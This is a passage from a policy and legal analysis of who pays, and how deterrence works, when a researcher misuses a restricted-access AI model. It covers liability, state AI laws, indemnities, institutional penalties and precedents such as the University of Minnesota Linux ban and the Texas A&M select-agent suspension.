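The dissent has a point, because this patient recovered nothing from the clinic under the rules that supposedly encouraged clinics to be careful. If a stranger uses a restricted model to hack a hospital, the hospital has even less say than the patient did over who gets access. But if institutions had to pay for every act of a determined insider, some would refuse to host the research, including research that helps hospitals defend themselves.

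A claim against the host of a restricted model may be stronger than the patient's was. Under its biology terms, OpenAI requires the customer to name someone to watch for insider threats. An institution that has signed those terms would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen insider misuse. Breaking the promise wouldn't automatically prove negligence towards the hospital, but the hospital's lawyers would want to show the jury the contract.

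A careless principal investigator could also make the university liable. If the investigator ignored a colleague's warning that the postdoc was scanning hospital networks, the investigator may have been negligent. Supervising the postdoc is part of the investigator's job, so a court could hold the university vicariously liable for that negligence even if the postdoc's attack was a private vendetta.

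### The provider's own negligence

The hospital could also argue that the provider, usually the richest party, was negligent. The provider may have approved a laboratory that barely existed or ignored a burst of suspicious requests. A claimant could also challenge a design choice, such as leaving out live blocking for approved customers.

The provider would probably deny that it owed a duty of care to a stranger it had never dealt with. It would also argue that the postdoc's deliberate crime, rather than its own mistake, caused the harm. That argument is weaker if the crime is exactly what the provider should have guarded against, and a company can't easily call misuse unforeseeable after building a vetting programme to prevent it.

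The type of loss may matter more. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, where the claimant suffers no injury or property damage. Much of the hospital's $4 million loss is lost income from cancelled treatment, so a court could find that the provider was careless and still award little. The same restriction could apply to a negligence claim against the university. There is little case law on these questions for AI providers, and a provider might well settle to avoid setting a precedent.

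### What California and New York require

Two state laws regulate the companies that build frontier models. Neither puts a duty on a host institution merely because its researchers use one.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. A laboratory that lightly retrains someone else's model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power that the laboratory itself has used or intends to use.

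New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, uses the same computing threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the act's definition of "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, so state universities seem to fall outside it. The act also exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such exemption. A university that trained its own frontier model could therefore have duties in California, though very few could afford to train one.

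Both laws cover restricted releases. Making a model available to a third party counts as deploying it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A provider that gives a frontier model to a university biology department must therefore publish a transparency report, including any general restrictions on the model's use. Giving the model to a safety institute for testing doesn't create that duty.

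A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer's framework commits it to vetting institutions and it approves an unsuitable one, either state could penalise the developer under these laws, but not the institution.

Neither law would help the hospital much. Both define catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and the RAISE Act expressly gives private parties no right to sue.

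SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, so an ordinary negligence claim remains possible. The legislature also found that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. The hospital could quote that finding in court, but it is a statement of purpose and doesn't create a duty the hospital can enforce.

### Why many public universities can't sign the indemnity

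A provider that pays the hospital will want to recover the money from the institution, most obviously through an indemnity. An indemnity can apply even when the researcher acted outside the scope of employment, so a clause like the one in OpenAI's biology terms could make a private university pay for an attack motivated by a personal grudge, for which a court would never otherwise have held it liable.

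The indemnity may still not protect the provider against the hospital's claim, because the hospital would probably win only by showing that the provider itself was negligent. In some states, one party can't agree to cover another's negligence, according to United Educators' *Avoid Unfavorable Indemnity Provisions in Institution Contracts*. Where the law allows it, courts often want explicit wording, and OpenAI's clause doesn't mention OpenAI's own negligence.

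Many public universities can't promise to pay a company's legal bills. The University of Texas System's *Explanation of Indemnification Limitations and Insurance* gives two reasons. The Texas constitution forbids the state to lend its credit or grant public money to a private party without express authority, and an open-ended promise of this kind would do that. Texas also has sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue the state in its own courts without the legislature's consent.

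The Texas Tort Claims Act allows only a narrow range of injury claims against the university, those involving vehicles, motor-driven equipment or, in some cases, tangible property. It caps the university's liability at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per occurrence for injury or death, and $100,000 per occurrence for property damage. The state's general policy is not to buy commercial liability insurance for its employees' wrongs, so there is usually no insurer to pursue.

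Other states have similar limits. Middle Tennessee State University's *Contract Office* rejects terms that would make the university indemnify a vendor or pay its legal fees. Eastern Connecticut State University's *Indemnification/Hold Harmless Provision* treats a promise to indemnify as a waiver of the state's immunity. The Colorado State University System's *CSUS Board Indemnification Policy*, however, allows indemnities when the law or the policy permits them or the board approves them.

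A university may still object to a milder clause that only makes it responsible for its own people. Arizona State University's *Indemnification, Insurance & Choice of Laws* warns staff that a clause may amount to an indemnity if it says the university "is responsible for," "represents" or "warrants" something. A cautious state university might therefore object to the warranties in OpenAI's terms as well as the indemnity.

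Without an indemnity, the provider can still cut off access or sue the researcher. It may also have a contract claim against the university, but immunity and limits on damages could reduce how much it recovers. It can also buy its own insurance or monitor public universities more closely. Refusing to deal with them would be simpler but would exclude a large share of American science.

### Following the $4 million

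A hypothetical case shows who ends up paying. Everyone is in the United States, since suing a researcher abroad adds further problems. The postdoc can pay $50,000. The hospital accuses the provider of vetting the laboratory carelessly, and the provider settles for $1 million. The access contract contains an indemnity worded like OpenAI's. The host institution supervised the postdoc properly and had no warning.

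The host is a private university, a public university in Texas, or a small security company with $2 million in insurance and assets. "Private motive" means the postdoc had a grudge. "Work motive" means the postdoc wanted results for the host and a court finds that the attack was within the scope of employment.

| Host | Who ends up paying the $1 million settlement | Hospital's remaining loss, private motive | Hospital's remaining loss, work motive |
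|---|---|---|---|
| Private university | The university, if the indemnity holds | $2.95 million | $0 |
| Texas public university | The provider | $2.95 million | $2.85 million to $3 million |
| Small company | The company, if the indemnity holds | $2.95 million | $0.95 million or more |

If the postdoc acted from a private motive, the hospital loses the same amount wherever the postdoc works. It collects $50,000 from the postdoc and a $1 million settlement from the provider, and nobody owes it the rest. The type of host institution affects only who bears the cost of the settlement. The private university bears it, even though it neither caused the attack nor could have foreseen it, unless a court refuses to make it cover the provider's own negligence.

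If the private university's principal investigator had ignored a warning, the hospital could try to recover the other $2.95 million through a negligent supervision claim. The hospital has no equivalent of the government fraud claim that Duke University settled over falsified research.

If the postdoc misused the access to help the laboratory, the private university is vicariously liable for any losses the hospital hasn't already recovered, and a wealthy university can pay them. The hospital would therefore want to prove that the postdoc had this motive, while the university would insist that the postdoc was acting on their own. The university may be the only party with the emails and lab notebooks that could settle the question.

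In Texas, the postdoc's work motive hardly helps the hospital. The Tort Claims Act almost certainly doesn't cover a hacked network, and even if a court stretched it to do so, its $100,000 limit for property damage is 2.5% of the loss. Texas law can also protect public employees from personal liability for acts within the scope of their jobs. If it protected the postdoc, the hospital couldn't recover the $50,000 from the postdoc either, so its remaining loss could reach $3 million. Even if the university had ignored warnings, the result probably wouldn't change, because its immunity also covers most claims for careless supervision.

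The small company has no immunity, and an employee who attacked the hospital to impress a client was arguably working for the business. But the hospital is owed $2.95 million, which a large company could pay, and this company has only $2 million. The provider may also want its $1 million back from the same funds, so the hospital could get less than $2 million. The company's insurer may refuse to pay for a deliberate attack, and the shareholders generally don't have to make up the difference.

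The hospital may have its own cyber insurance. After paying a claim, the insurer can usually take over the hospital's right to sue, but it would face the same immunities, limits and defendants who can't pay.

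## How is punishing an institution supposed to deter a researcher?

A provider can punish an institution without winning a lawsuit, by withdrawing the model. In theory, the threat of withdrawal deters misuse in two steps. The institution wants to keep its access, so it monitors its researchers and punishes those who break the rules. The researchers expect this and decide that misuse isn't worth the risk.

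Either step can fail. The university may respond to the threat by taking care not to find out about misuse, and a researcher who is leaving next month may not care what the university does.

### The Know Your Scientist proposal

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, February 2026) develops this idea most fully. The paper is about AI tools for biology, such as models that predict a protein's shape or design a new protein. It doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's trusted access programmes for biologists raise many of the same questions.

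Screening software can compare a newly designed protein with known pathogens, but the design may not resemble any of them, and no software can reliably predict whether an unfamiliar protein would be harmful. Feldman and colleagues therefore propose that providers focus more on who the user is, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

A researcher would apply through their own institution. The institution would confirm the researcher's identity and role, judge whether the project is legitimate, and check government sanctions lists. The provider would keep a list of institutions whose checks it accepts, with stricter standards for riskier models. A small protein model might be open to most research institutions, while a model that designs whole genomes might be open only to those with a proven record of oversight.

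Institutions could also sponsor visitors and independent researchers, and would be accountable for them. If institutions refuse to sponsor someone, Feldman and colleagues would count that as a sign of risk. This seems a little harsh, since an institution may refuse only because it doesn't know the person or doesn't want the extra work.

After admitting a researcher, the provider would screen the model's outputs. If a researcher working on a flu vaccine generated something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer would probably let the work continue. The reviewer would look more closely if the same output came from someone who had promised to study mitochondrial genomes. The provider would also watch for patterns, such as a user who keeps triggering warnings, but a person would have to review the case before anyone lost access.

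A researcher who lied about a project or got around the safeguards would lose access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for such people, or failed to deal with their misconduct, could lose access for everyone there. Providers would also share an exclusion list, so that they could all refuse access to people and institutions that one of them had barred. They could do all this through their terms of service, without a new law. US funding agencies could also make similar controls a condition of their grants.

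Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can't control models that anyone can download, and that a hostile state could set up a front institution to vouch for its agents. Providers would have to find out by trial and error how sensitive the warnings should be. The proposal also leaves each provider to decide the details of appeals, review times and the criteria for trusting an institution.

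Feldman and colleagues concede that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders, because a scientist with a real job could do legitimate work while slowly testing the system's limits. They expect the scheme to work best against lone actors. But an institutional sanction needs to deter insiders at reputable universities, and the paper does not test whether the threat of an institution-wide ban changes how they behave.

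### How NTI's framework differs

A month earlier, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) had proposed a milder system. The paper was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and drew on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop.

One proposal sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the next level, a provider would check for something like an institutional email address before handing over the full model. At the highest level, the user would need a specific project, and the provider might check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work. If the provider instead keeps the model on its own servers and oversees its use, the user would need to pass only the checks for the level below.

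In this framework, the institution mainly helps show that the user is genuine. A university that confirms a biologist's project hasn't promised to watch the biologist afterwards. If the provider notices something suspicious, it can contact the user or refuse to answer. A few of the project's participants also suggested involving law enforcement where necessary. Carter and Butchello concentrate on admission and oversight, and do not rely on the threat of punishing the institution.

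They also worry more about fairness. They want providers to apply legitimacy criteria flexibly, because these checks tend to favour rich, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Institution-wide penalties could make this problem worse, because a university that might lose a valuable model over one person's conduct has a good reason not to sponsor an unknown scientist from a small institute abroad.

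NTI's approach gives institutions little reason either to monitor their researchers or to hide what they find. Know Your Scientist creates a much stronger incentive, and the economics of corporate liability suggests that it could lead institutions to do either.

### Why not punish only the researcher?

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains why the law can't rely mainly on punishing individual wrongdoers. Employees often can't pay for the harm they cause, and an employer can often identify and punish a culprit more cheaply than the state can. If everyone were rational and could pay for the harm they caused, the law could mostly leave employers alone.

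But making the employer pay doesn't guarantee that the employee will be careful. *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives the example of an employee who can reduce the risk of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Taking care prevents $15,000 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile for society.

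The company has to pay the full cost of any accident, so it also wants the employee to take care. But the worst it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wages of about $32,000. Taking care reduces the chance of losing those wages by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee. That is less than the $2,000 of effort it requires, so the employee would rather not take care.

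If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, the employee would lose about $133,000 in wages and fines after an accident. Reducing the risk by three points is then worth $4,000 to the employee, so taking care becomes the better choice. The company has to offer higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents.

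A university has even less power over a postdoc who might cause $4 million of damage to a hospital. Dismissal hurts only if the postdoc can't find an equally good job, and it hardly matters to someone whose contract is about to end. A provider can go further than the university by banning the researcher personally, so that the ban still applies at the next employer. Criminal prosecution is a much larger penalty. Punishing the institution therefore works better alongside penalties for the individual than in place of them.

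Polinsky and Shavell would reduce a company's liability by the amount of its employee's fine, because the company already pays part of that fine through higher wages. This reasoning applies to accidents, but Arlen and Kraakman point out that a company doesn't need to pay employees extra for the risk of being punished for deliberate wrongs it doesn't want them to commit. By that logic, a provider shouldn't reduce a university's penalty just because its researcher went to prison.

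Institutions can also help find the culprit. Writing about corporate crime, Coffee (2022) argues that the threat of prosecution deters executives, but that prosecutors struggle to identify and convict senior ones. Punishing the company gives it a reason to monitor its staff and turn in those responsible. Similarly, when several people in a laboratory could have used an account, the AI provider needs the institution's help to identify who misused it.

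### Why an institution may prefer not to look

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent misconduct from measures that uncover it. Removing a former student's login prevents misuse, while reading the laboratory's old requests might uncover that someone misused the model last year.

A fixed penalty for every detected wrong works well for prevention, because the institution knows its own laboratories better than the provider does and can choose the cheapest way to make them safer. But the same penalty can discourage the institution from looking for misuse, since whatever it finds may be used against it. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) describes this problem.

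Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which penalizing a company discourages it from monitoring its employees. If nobody monitors them, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one wrong in five, so the company pays one penalty on average. If the company monitors them, only three break the law, but the authorities learn about half of the wrongs. The company then pays one and a half penalties on average, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger penalty widens this gap, which makes monitoring even less attractive.

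The example depends on the evidence getting out. Prosecutors can demand a company's records, and employees may talk, even if the company hopes to keep its findings private. OpenAI's biology terms require an institution to report even suspected misuse, so discovering a problem almost automatically exposes it to a penalty.

Know Your Scientist has the same weakness. If a provider bans institutions that "repeatedly vouch for problematic users", a university that looks hard for problems may appear to have more of them than one that never checks. The proposal would also punish institutions for failing to deal with misconduct. This is a better test because a university can pass it by acting on what it finds. Feldman and colleagues don't say how a provider should treat an institution that reports its own researchers.

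### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone at a university misuses a restricted model, and a 20% chance that the provider finds out. If it does, the university loses access, which costs it $5 million in delayed research and lost grants. The university's expected loss is 10% × 20% × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. These figures are invented to illustrate its incentive to prevent misuse.

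For $60,000 a year, the university could pay someone to review how its researchers use the model. The reviews would halve the risk of misuse to 5% but raise the chance of detection to 50%. The expected loss would be 5% × 50% × $5 million, or $125,000. After paying for the reviews, the university would be $85,000 a year worse off than if it had done nothing.

Society would probably still be better off with the programme. If each case of misuse did $4 million of damage, like the attack on the hospital, the programme would prevent an average of $200,000 of harm a year for $60,000. Increasing the penalty tenfold wouldn't persuade the university to adopt the programme, because it would expect to lose $1.25 million with it and $1 million without it.

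A lower penalty for universities that monitor researchers and report misuse could give them a financial reason to do so. If running a monitoring programme cut the penalty to $1 million, a university's expected loss would fall to $25,000. Adding the programme's $60,000 cost brings the total to $85,000, which is $15,000 less than doing nothing.

| What the university does | Chance of misuse | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Programme cost | Total |
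|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 20% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Monitors, with no reduction in the penalty | 5% | 50% | $125,000 | $60,000 | $185,000 |
| Monitors, with a $1 million penalty in every case | 5% | 50% | $25,000 | $60,000 | $85,000 |
| Monitors, with a $1 million penalty only if it reports first | 5% | 50% | $65,000 | $60,000 | $125,000 |
| Announces monitoring but doesn't do it | 5%, if researchers believe it | 20% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |

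The saving disappears if the university gets the lower penalty only for cases it reports before the provider finds them. Suppose the provider still detects 20% of misuse first and charges the full $5 million, while the university reports another 30%. The total rises to $125,000, and the university would again do better without the programme.

Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to reduce the penalty for any company that monitored properly and reported everything it found, even if it missed the case in question. OpenAI's biology terms don't offer such a reduction.

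Even a lower penalty for reporting may not be enough to make the university report. Once it has discovered misuse, it can report it and lose $1 million for certain, or stay silent and face a 20% chance of losing $5 million, an average loss of $1 million. An administrator who cared only about money would be indifferent. In practice, the chance of being caught may be higher than 20%, since someone at the university now knows about the misuse. A careful provider would still make the penalty for reporting clearly smaller, or the penalty for concealment larger.

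The last row of the table is more worrying. Researchers usually can't see whether anyone reads their requests, so the university could announce a monitoring programme and not pay for it. This would be the cheapest option as long as researchers believed the announcement. But they may work out that the university has little reason to follow through, and ignore the announcement.

Real monitoring would be cheaper than pretending to monitor only if the penalty for pretending exceeded $8.5 million, which is more than the university loses if one provider cuts it off. The provider could instead inspect the programme before anything goes wrong, as Arlen and Kraakman suggest for companies that couldn't afford a larger fine. Anthropic's console checks already do this for some security settings, but it is hard to assess with software how well a person reviews researchers' requests.

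Someone also has to decide whether the monitoring was good enough to earn the lower penalty. If the standard is too low, universities will monitor too little, and if it is too high, they will waste money on reviews. Coffee argues that companies should get leniency only for objective conduct that helps deterrence. For a university, that might mean a dated report and the relevant records rather than a long policy document.

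The $1 million penalty is also much smaller than the one Arlen and Kraakman recommend. They would set the reduced penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that the institution bears the full cost of the risk it creates. With $4 million of harm and a 50% chance of detection, that comes to $8 million. Withdrawing access worth $5 million can't impose a penalty that large, and the gap would be much larger if someone used the model to start an epidemic.

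All of this assumes that the university acts like a single person trying to save money. But the compliance office might pay the $60,000 while the biology department bears the $5 million loss, so the people who could prevent misuse may not feel threatened. Conversely, a university president may fear a scandal so much that the university pays for the programme even when it costs more than it is expected to save.

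### Is a likely penalty better than a harsh one?

The example also assumes that monitoring halves misuse, but there is no direct evidence of this for restricted AI models. The best evidence about deterrence comes from ordinary crime. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US Justice Department summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes deterrence as a theory of choice in which people weigh what they would gain from a crime against what they would lose.

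Those costs depend on how likely and how severe the punishment is. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, young people barely changed their behaviour when they turned 18 and began to face adult courts.

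Severity sometimes does matter. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two convictions for serious crimes risked at least 25 years in prison for a third. They were arrested about 20% less often than similar people who had also stood trial for a second such crime but had only one serious conviction. This is a fairly modest effect for such a severe penalty. In a randomised trial on unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay.

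Nagin infers that punishment has to be unpleasant to deter people, but not extreme. A university that catches every borrowed login but responds only with an email probably won't deter many people. A week without access, imposed nearly every time, might work better than a lifetime ban that almost nobody expects to receive.

Much of the harm to a researcher who is caught may also come from other people's reactions. Nagin notes that an arrest can damage someone's relationships and social standing whatever sentence follows. A scientist might similarly lose collaborators and good references before the university has finished its inquiry. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, argue that punishing an organisation can also deter individuals by expressing social condemnation. If one laboratory lost access to a model over a shared password, researchers in neighbouring laboratories might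 stop thinking of password sharing as a harmless favour.

Tyler (2025) similarly ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, partly because researchers have studied it much less. If speed does matter, providers have an advantage over universities, whose inquiries are slower.

The situation of a postdoc with a login is closer to that of an office worker. *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse* (D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta, 2009) applies deterrence theory to people who misuse their own organisation's computer systems. It cites industry statistics that trace 50% to 75% of security incidents to sources inside the organisation. The theory suggests that some controls can deter misuse by making the threat of punishment seem greater.

 

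Feldman and colleagues cite the same study to support telling users that the provider monitors them. But Nagin's ranking may not apply to these users. Postdocs are more like office workers with careers to protect than like people with several convictions, and such workers may fear dismissal even when it is unlikely.

None of this evidence covers someone who wants to build a weapon and is willing to go to prison for it. Deterrence is more likely to work on a researcher who lends out a login or runs a side project, and who would stop if there were a real chance of trouble.

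### Rival models and shared exclusion lists

Losing access costs $5 million only if the university has no good substitute. If a rival's model can do 80% of the same work, the loss falls to $1 million, and the expected loss without a monitoring programme falls to $20,000 a year. Reducing the penalty for universities that monitor could not then justify spending $60,000 on the programme. Even if the provider waived the penalty completely, the programme would pay for itself only if losing access cost more than $3 million.

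An institution barred by Anthropic could apply to OpenAI, or the other way round. Feldman and colleagues worry that a company will hesitate to ban a customer who can move straight to a competitor.

Feldman and colleagues' shared exclusion list would deal with both problems. They compare it to the systems banks use to share information about suspicious customers. If all the main providers joined, a banned university would lose every restricted model at once, and that penalty might even be large enough to make faking monitoring not worth the risk.

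A shared list would also spread one company's mistakes, so a false alarm could shut an innocent researcher out of the field. Since the proposal leaves appeals to each provider, a researcher who cleared their name with one company might still have to persuade the others. The list would need to distinguish a borrowed password from an attempt to make a toxin. Rival companies that agree not to serve someone may also have to worry about competition law.

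The list could also discourage self-reporting. A university might report misuse even if it faced a $1 million penalty from one provider, but not if four others would also cut it off. Providers could solve this by listing only the researcher when the institution reports promptly.

No list can cover open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that these models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are still some months behind. A two-year ban may therefore hurt most in its first year, before an open-weight model catches up with the one the university lost access to.

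Honest laboratories may care a lot about those months because they are competing to publish first, but an older open-weight model could be good enough for an attacker. Open-weight models therefore weaken the threat most for the people providers most want to deter, although those people also have less reason to seek restricted access.

### Punishing colleagues who did nothing wrong

Suppose 40 laboratories at a university use a restricted model and a postdoc in one of them misuses it. If the provider bans the whole university, it punishes 39 laboratories that could not have prevented the misuse. A doctoral student in one of those 39 could lose a year's work.

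Company fines raise a similar objection, because shareholders pay for crimes they knew nothing about. But shareholders can spread that risk by investing in many companies, while doctoral students usually have no second thesis to fall back on if their institution is punished.

Defenders of institutional penalties reply that an institution won't monitor its staff or hand over wrongdoers unless it has something to lose. Feldman and colleagues add that access is "a privilege, not a right". A provider may also have a practical reason to suspend everyone. If it approved all 40 laboratories because it trusted the university's checks, and those checks prove worthless, it no longer knows whether the other 39 are safe.

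This is a good argument for suspending a university that approved people without checking them. It is much weaker when the university was careful but a skilled liar deceived it. It also doesn't justify punishing everyone when the provider could suspend one laboratory, stop approving new users or inspect the university's controls. Feldman and colleagues reserve institution-wide bans for repeated failures. This makes the objection less serious but doesn't remove it, because the doctoral student is no more to blame for the third failure than for the first.

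Collective punishment can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring, contrary to the common view that the threat of ruin keeps firms honest. To see one way this could happen at a university, suppose each of its 40 laboratories has a 1% chance a year of a detected breach, and any breach ends access for all of them. A laboratory that eliminates its own risk reduces its chance of losing access only from 33.1% to 32.4%. If the provider punished only the laboratory at fault, the same effort would reduce that chance from 1% to zero.

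The central administration has a stronger reason to act, because it cares about all 40 laboratories. But it relies on people inside each laboratory to tell it about misuse. A labmate who reports a borrowed login could cause hundreds of colleagues to lose access, and those colleagues might well find out who made the report. Unless the provider has promised that a prompt report won't lead to a wider ban, the labmate may say nothing.

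## What happened when institutions lost access because of their researchers?

There doesn't seem to be a public case of an AI provider cutting off a whole university because of one researcher, so the closest evidence comes from other fields. Linux developers barred the University of Minnesota in 2021, a US regulator stopped Texas A&M University's work with dangerous pathogens in 2007, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million volunteers, banned four Chinese hospitals in 2026.

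### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. In August 2020, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota tested whether they could get maintainers to accept a security flaw hidden in a patch that seemed to fix something. They sent five patches from two accounts with false names, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

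The researchers said they hadn't asked the university's ethics board first because they didn't think of the project as research on people. The board later agreed and gave them an exemption. The maintainers had spent time reviewing fake patches without agreeing to take part, and many were furious. A university is unlikely to punish conduct that its own board has cleared, so threatening the university can't do much until it and the gatekeeper agree on what counts as misuse.

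The researchers revealed the experiment themselves in a paper, which came out in February 2021 according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. The ban came two months later, after Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, objected to patches from a separate Minnesota project on finding bugs automatically. He suspected that the university was deliberately sending bad code again. On 20 April he asked other developers to stop accepting its patches and began a review of all its earlier ones, according to Desde Linux's *Audit completed for all patches submitted by the University of Minnesota*.

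His suspicion was probably wrong. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the kernel, has a Technical Advisory Board of senior developers. Within two days, the board thought that the recent patches had been submitted in good faith. Corbet (2021), in *A statement on the UMN mess*, relayed its early view that the vast majority of the university's patches had been too. The university was banned over poor but apparently honest work, months after a deliberate deception that had not led to a ban.

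The university acted much faster than it would in a normal misconduct inquiry. The computer science department issued a statement on 21 April and suspended that line of research. According to University of Minnesota's *Linux incident*, the researchers apologized on 24 April, and the department replied to a list of demands from the Linux Foundation on 27 April. The demands included full disclosure of the flawed patches and withdrawal of the paper, and the researchers withdrew the paper. On 9 May, 19 days after the ban, the university accepted the advisory board's findings with one correction.

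The ban also created a lot of work for the people who imposed it. They had to re-review 435 changes associated with the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Most turned out to be sound. An AI provider that stopped trusting a university would similarly have to review the records of every laboratory there.

In the meantime, honest contributors were linked by name to the scandal. Developers who removed Minnesota's patches used a standard notice that described changes from the university's email addresses as submitted in "bad faith". In an exchange with kernel developer Machek (2021), board member Kees Cook conceded that the wording should have separated malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly.

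The ban probably wouldn't have stopped a repeat of the original experiment, because maintainers recognise the university mainly by its email addresses and the researchers had used false accounts. A ban by address mostly affects people who are open about where they work. The board's findings had a similar gap. In University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the department's one correction was that the board had missed a visiting student who sent four patches from a Gmail account.

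For the long term, the board recommended that someone check patches internally before researchers submit them, and offered to help write a guide to good practice, according to *The TAB report on the UMN affair* on LWN, a Linux news site.

This case resembles restricted model access only loosely. Minnesota had signed no contract with the kernel's developers, and it could still download and use Linux. It lost the right to contribute and a good deal of standing among the people who hire its graduates. Those losses prompted a public response within a day, so a university that lost a model it needed for its research would probably respond at least as fast. A model provider also checks identities before it gives anyone access, so a banned researcher would find it harder to come back under a false name.

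### Texas A&M and the Select Agent Program

The US government keeps a list of "select agents", which are germs and toxins that could seriously threaten public health or farming. To work with them, an institution must register with the Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture. The registration covers specific agents, people, rooms and kinds of work, and the institution must apply for an amendment before changing any of them.

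The institution must also appoint a Responsible Official with the authority to make scientists follow the rules and a duty to report thefts, losses and exposures. Each person who will have access needs individual approval after a security risk assessment, in which the FBI looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction. This assessment can't establish whether an approved scientist works safely, so the programme relies on the Responsible Official for that.

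In February 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, during an experiment in a high-containment laboratory. Blood tests in April suggested that three others had come into contact with the bacterium that causes Q fever, but none fell ill. The rules required the university to report both incidents to the CDC, but it reported neither at the time, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

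The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, learned of the infection in April 2007 from documents it had requested under Texas's public records law. On 20 April the CDC ordered the university to stop its work with *Brucella*, the bacterium involved. The group then obtained documents about the Q fever exposures, and the Dallas Morning News (2007) reported the exposures on 27 June. Three days later the CDC extended its order to all work with select agents at the university. *US Halts Bioweapons Research At Texas A&M After Safety Screw-Ups* (Whitty, 2007), citing *Nature*, noted that this was the first such ban on a whole institution.

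CDC inspectors then spent five days on campus in July and published a 21-page report at the end of August. They found, among other things, that scientists had worked with both bacteria without the necessary approval, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). The CDC kept the suspension in place until the university fixed the problems, as CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) reported.

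In September 2007, Texas A&M proposed to pay a fine of $10,000, but by February 2008 it had agreed to pay $1 million. According to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*, earlier penalties had mostly been between about $12,000 and $50,000, with one of $450,000 for the University of California over a shipment of anthrax.

Elsa Murano, the university's new president, said she had proposed the large payment in the hope of settling quickly so that research could resume. EHS Today's *University agrees to pay 1 million for lab safety breaches* also mentions an $18 million federal grant for research on bioterrorism agents. By then the full suspension had lasted almost eight months, and the CDC still had to inspect the laboratories again before lifting it. Murano estimated that the laboratory did about 1% of the university's research, so the suspension got the president's attention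 even though it affected only a small part of the university.

But the suspension may not explain the whole increase. A government spokesman said the rules allowed a fine of $500,000 per violation and that there were over a dozen violations, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The total could have exceeded $6 million, so $1 million may have looked like a good deal. Murano had also been president for only six weeks and had good reason to want to resolve the scandal she inherited from her predecessor.

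The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) penalized the university more for its own failings than for anything a rogue scientist did. Several of the allegations in the inspector general's list of penalties, *Select Agents and Toxins*, concern the Responsible Official. One was that the official hadn't obtained approval before researchers turned select agents into aerosols, fine airborne particles that people can inhale. The university denied liability, as parties to these settlements do.

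Texas A&M is therefore a good precedent for a university that signs OpenAI's biology terms and then misses the 24-hour deadline for reporting misuse, but a weaker one for a university that meets its obligations and has one dishonest postdoc.

The same list includes a later case in which, according to HHS OIG, a university ran restricted experiments without approval, told the CDC about them itself and cooperated fully with the investigation. It still had to settle, so universities can see that self-reporting won't spare them a penalty altogether. They can also see that Texas A&M paid far more than usual after keeping quiet, but that case involved so many other violations that it isn't clear how much of the extra was for the silence.

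Of the three cases, this one has oversight most like that of a trusted access programme. OpenAI's named safety lead does roughly the job of a Responsible Official, and Anthropic's limits on who can join an approved team are a bit like the laboratory programme's lists of approved people. Unlike any AI provider, though, the laboratory programme has inspectors with legal authority, and a laboratory it suspends can't simply get anthrax from another supplier.

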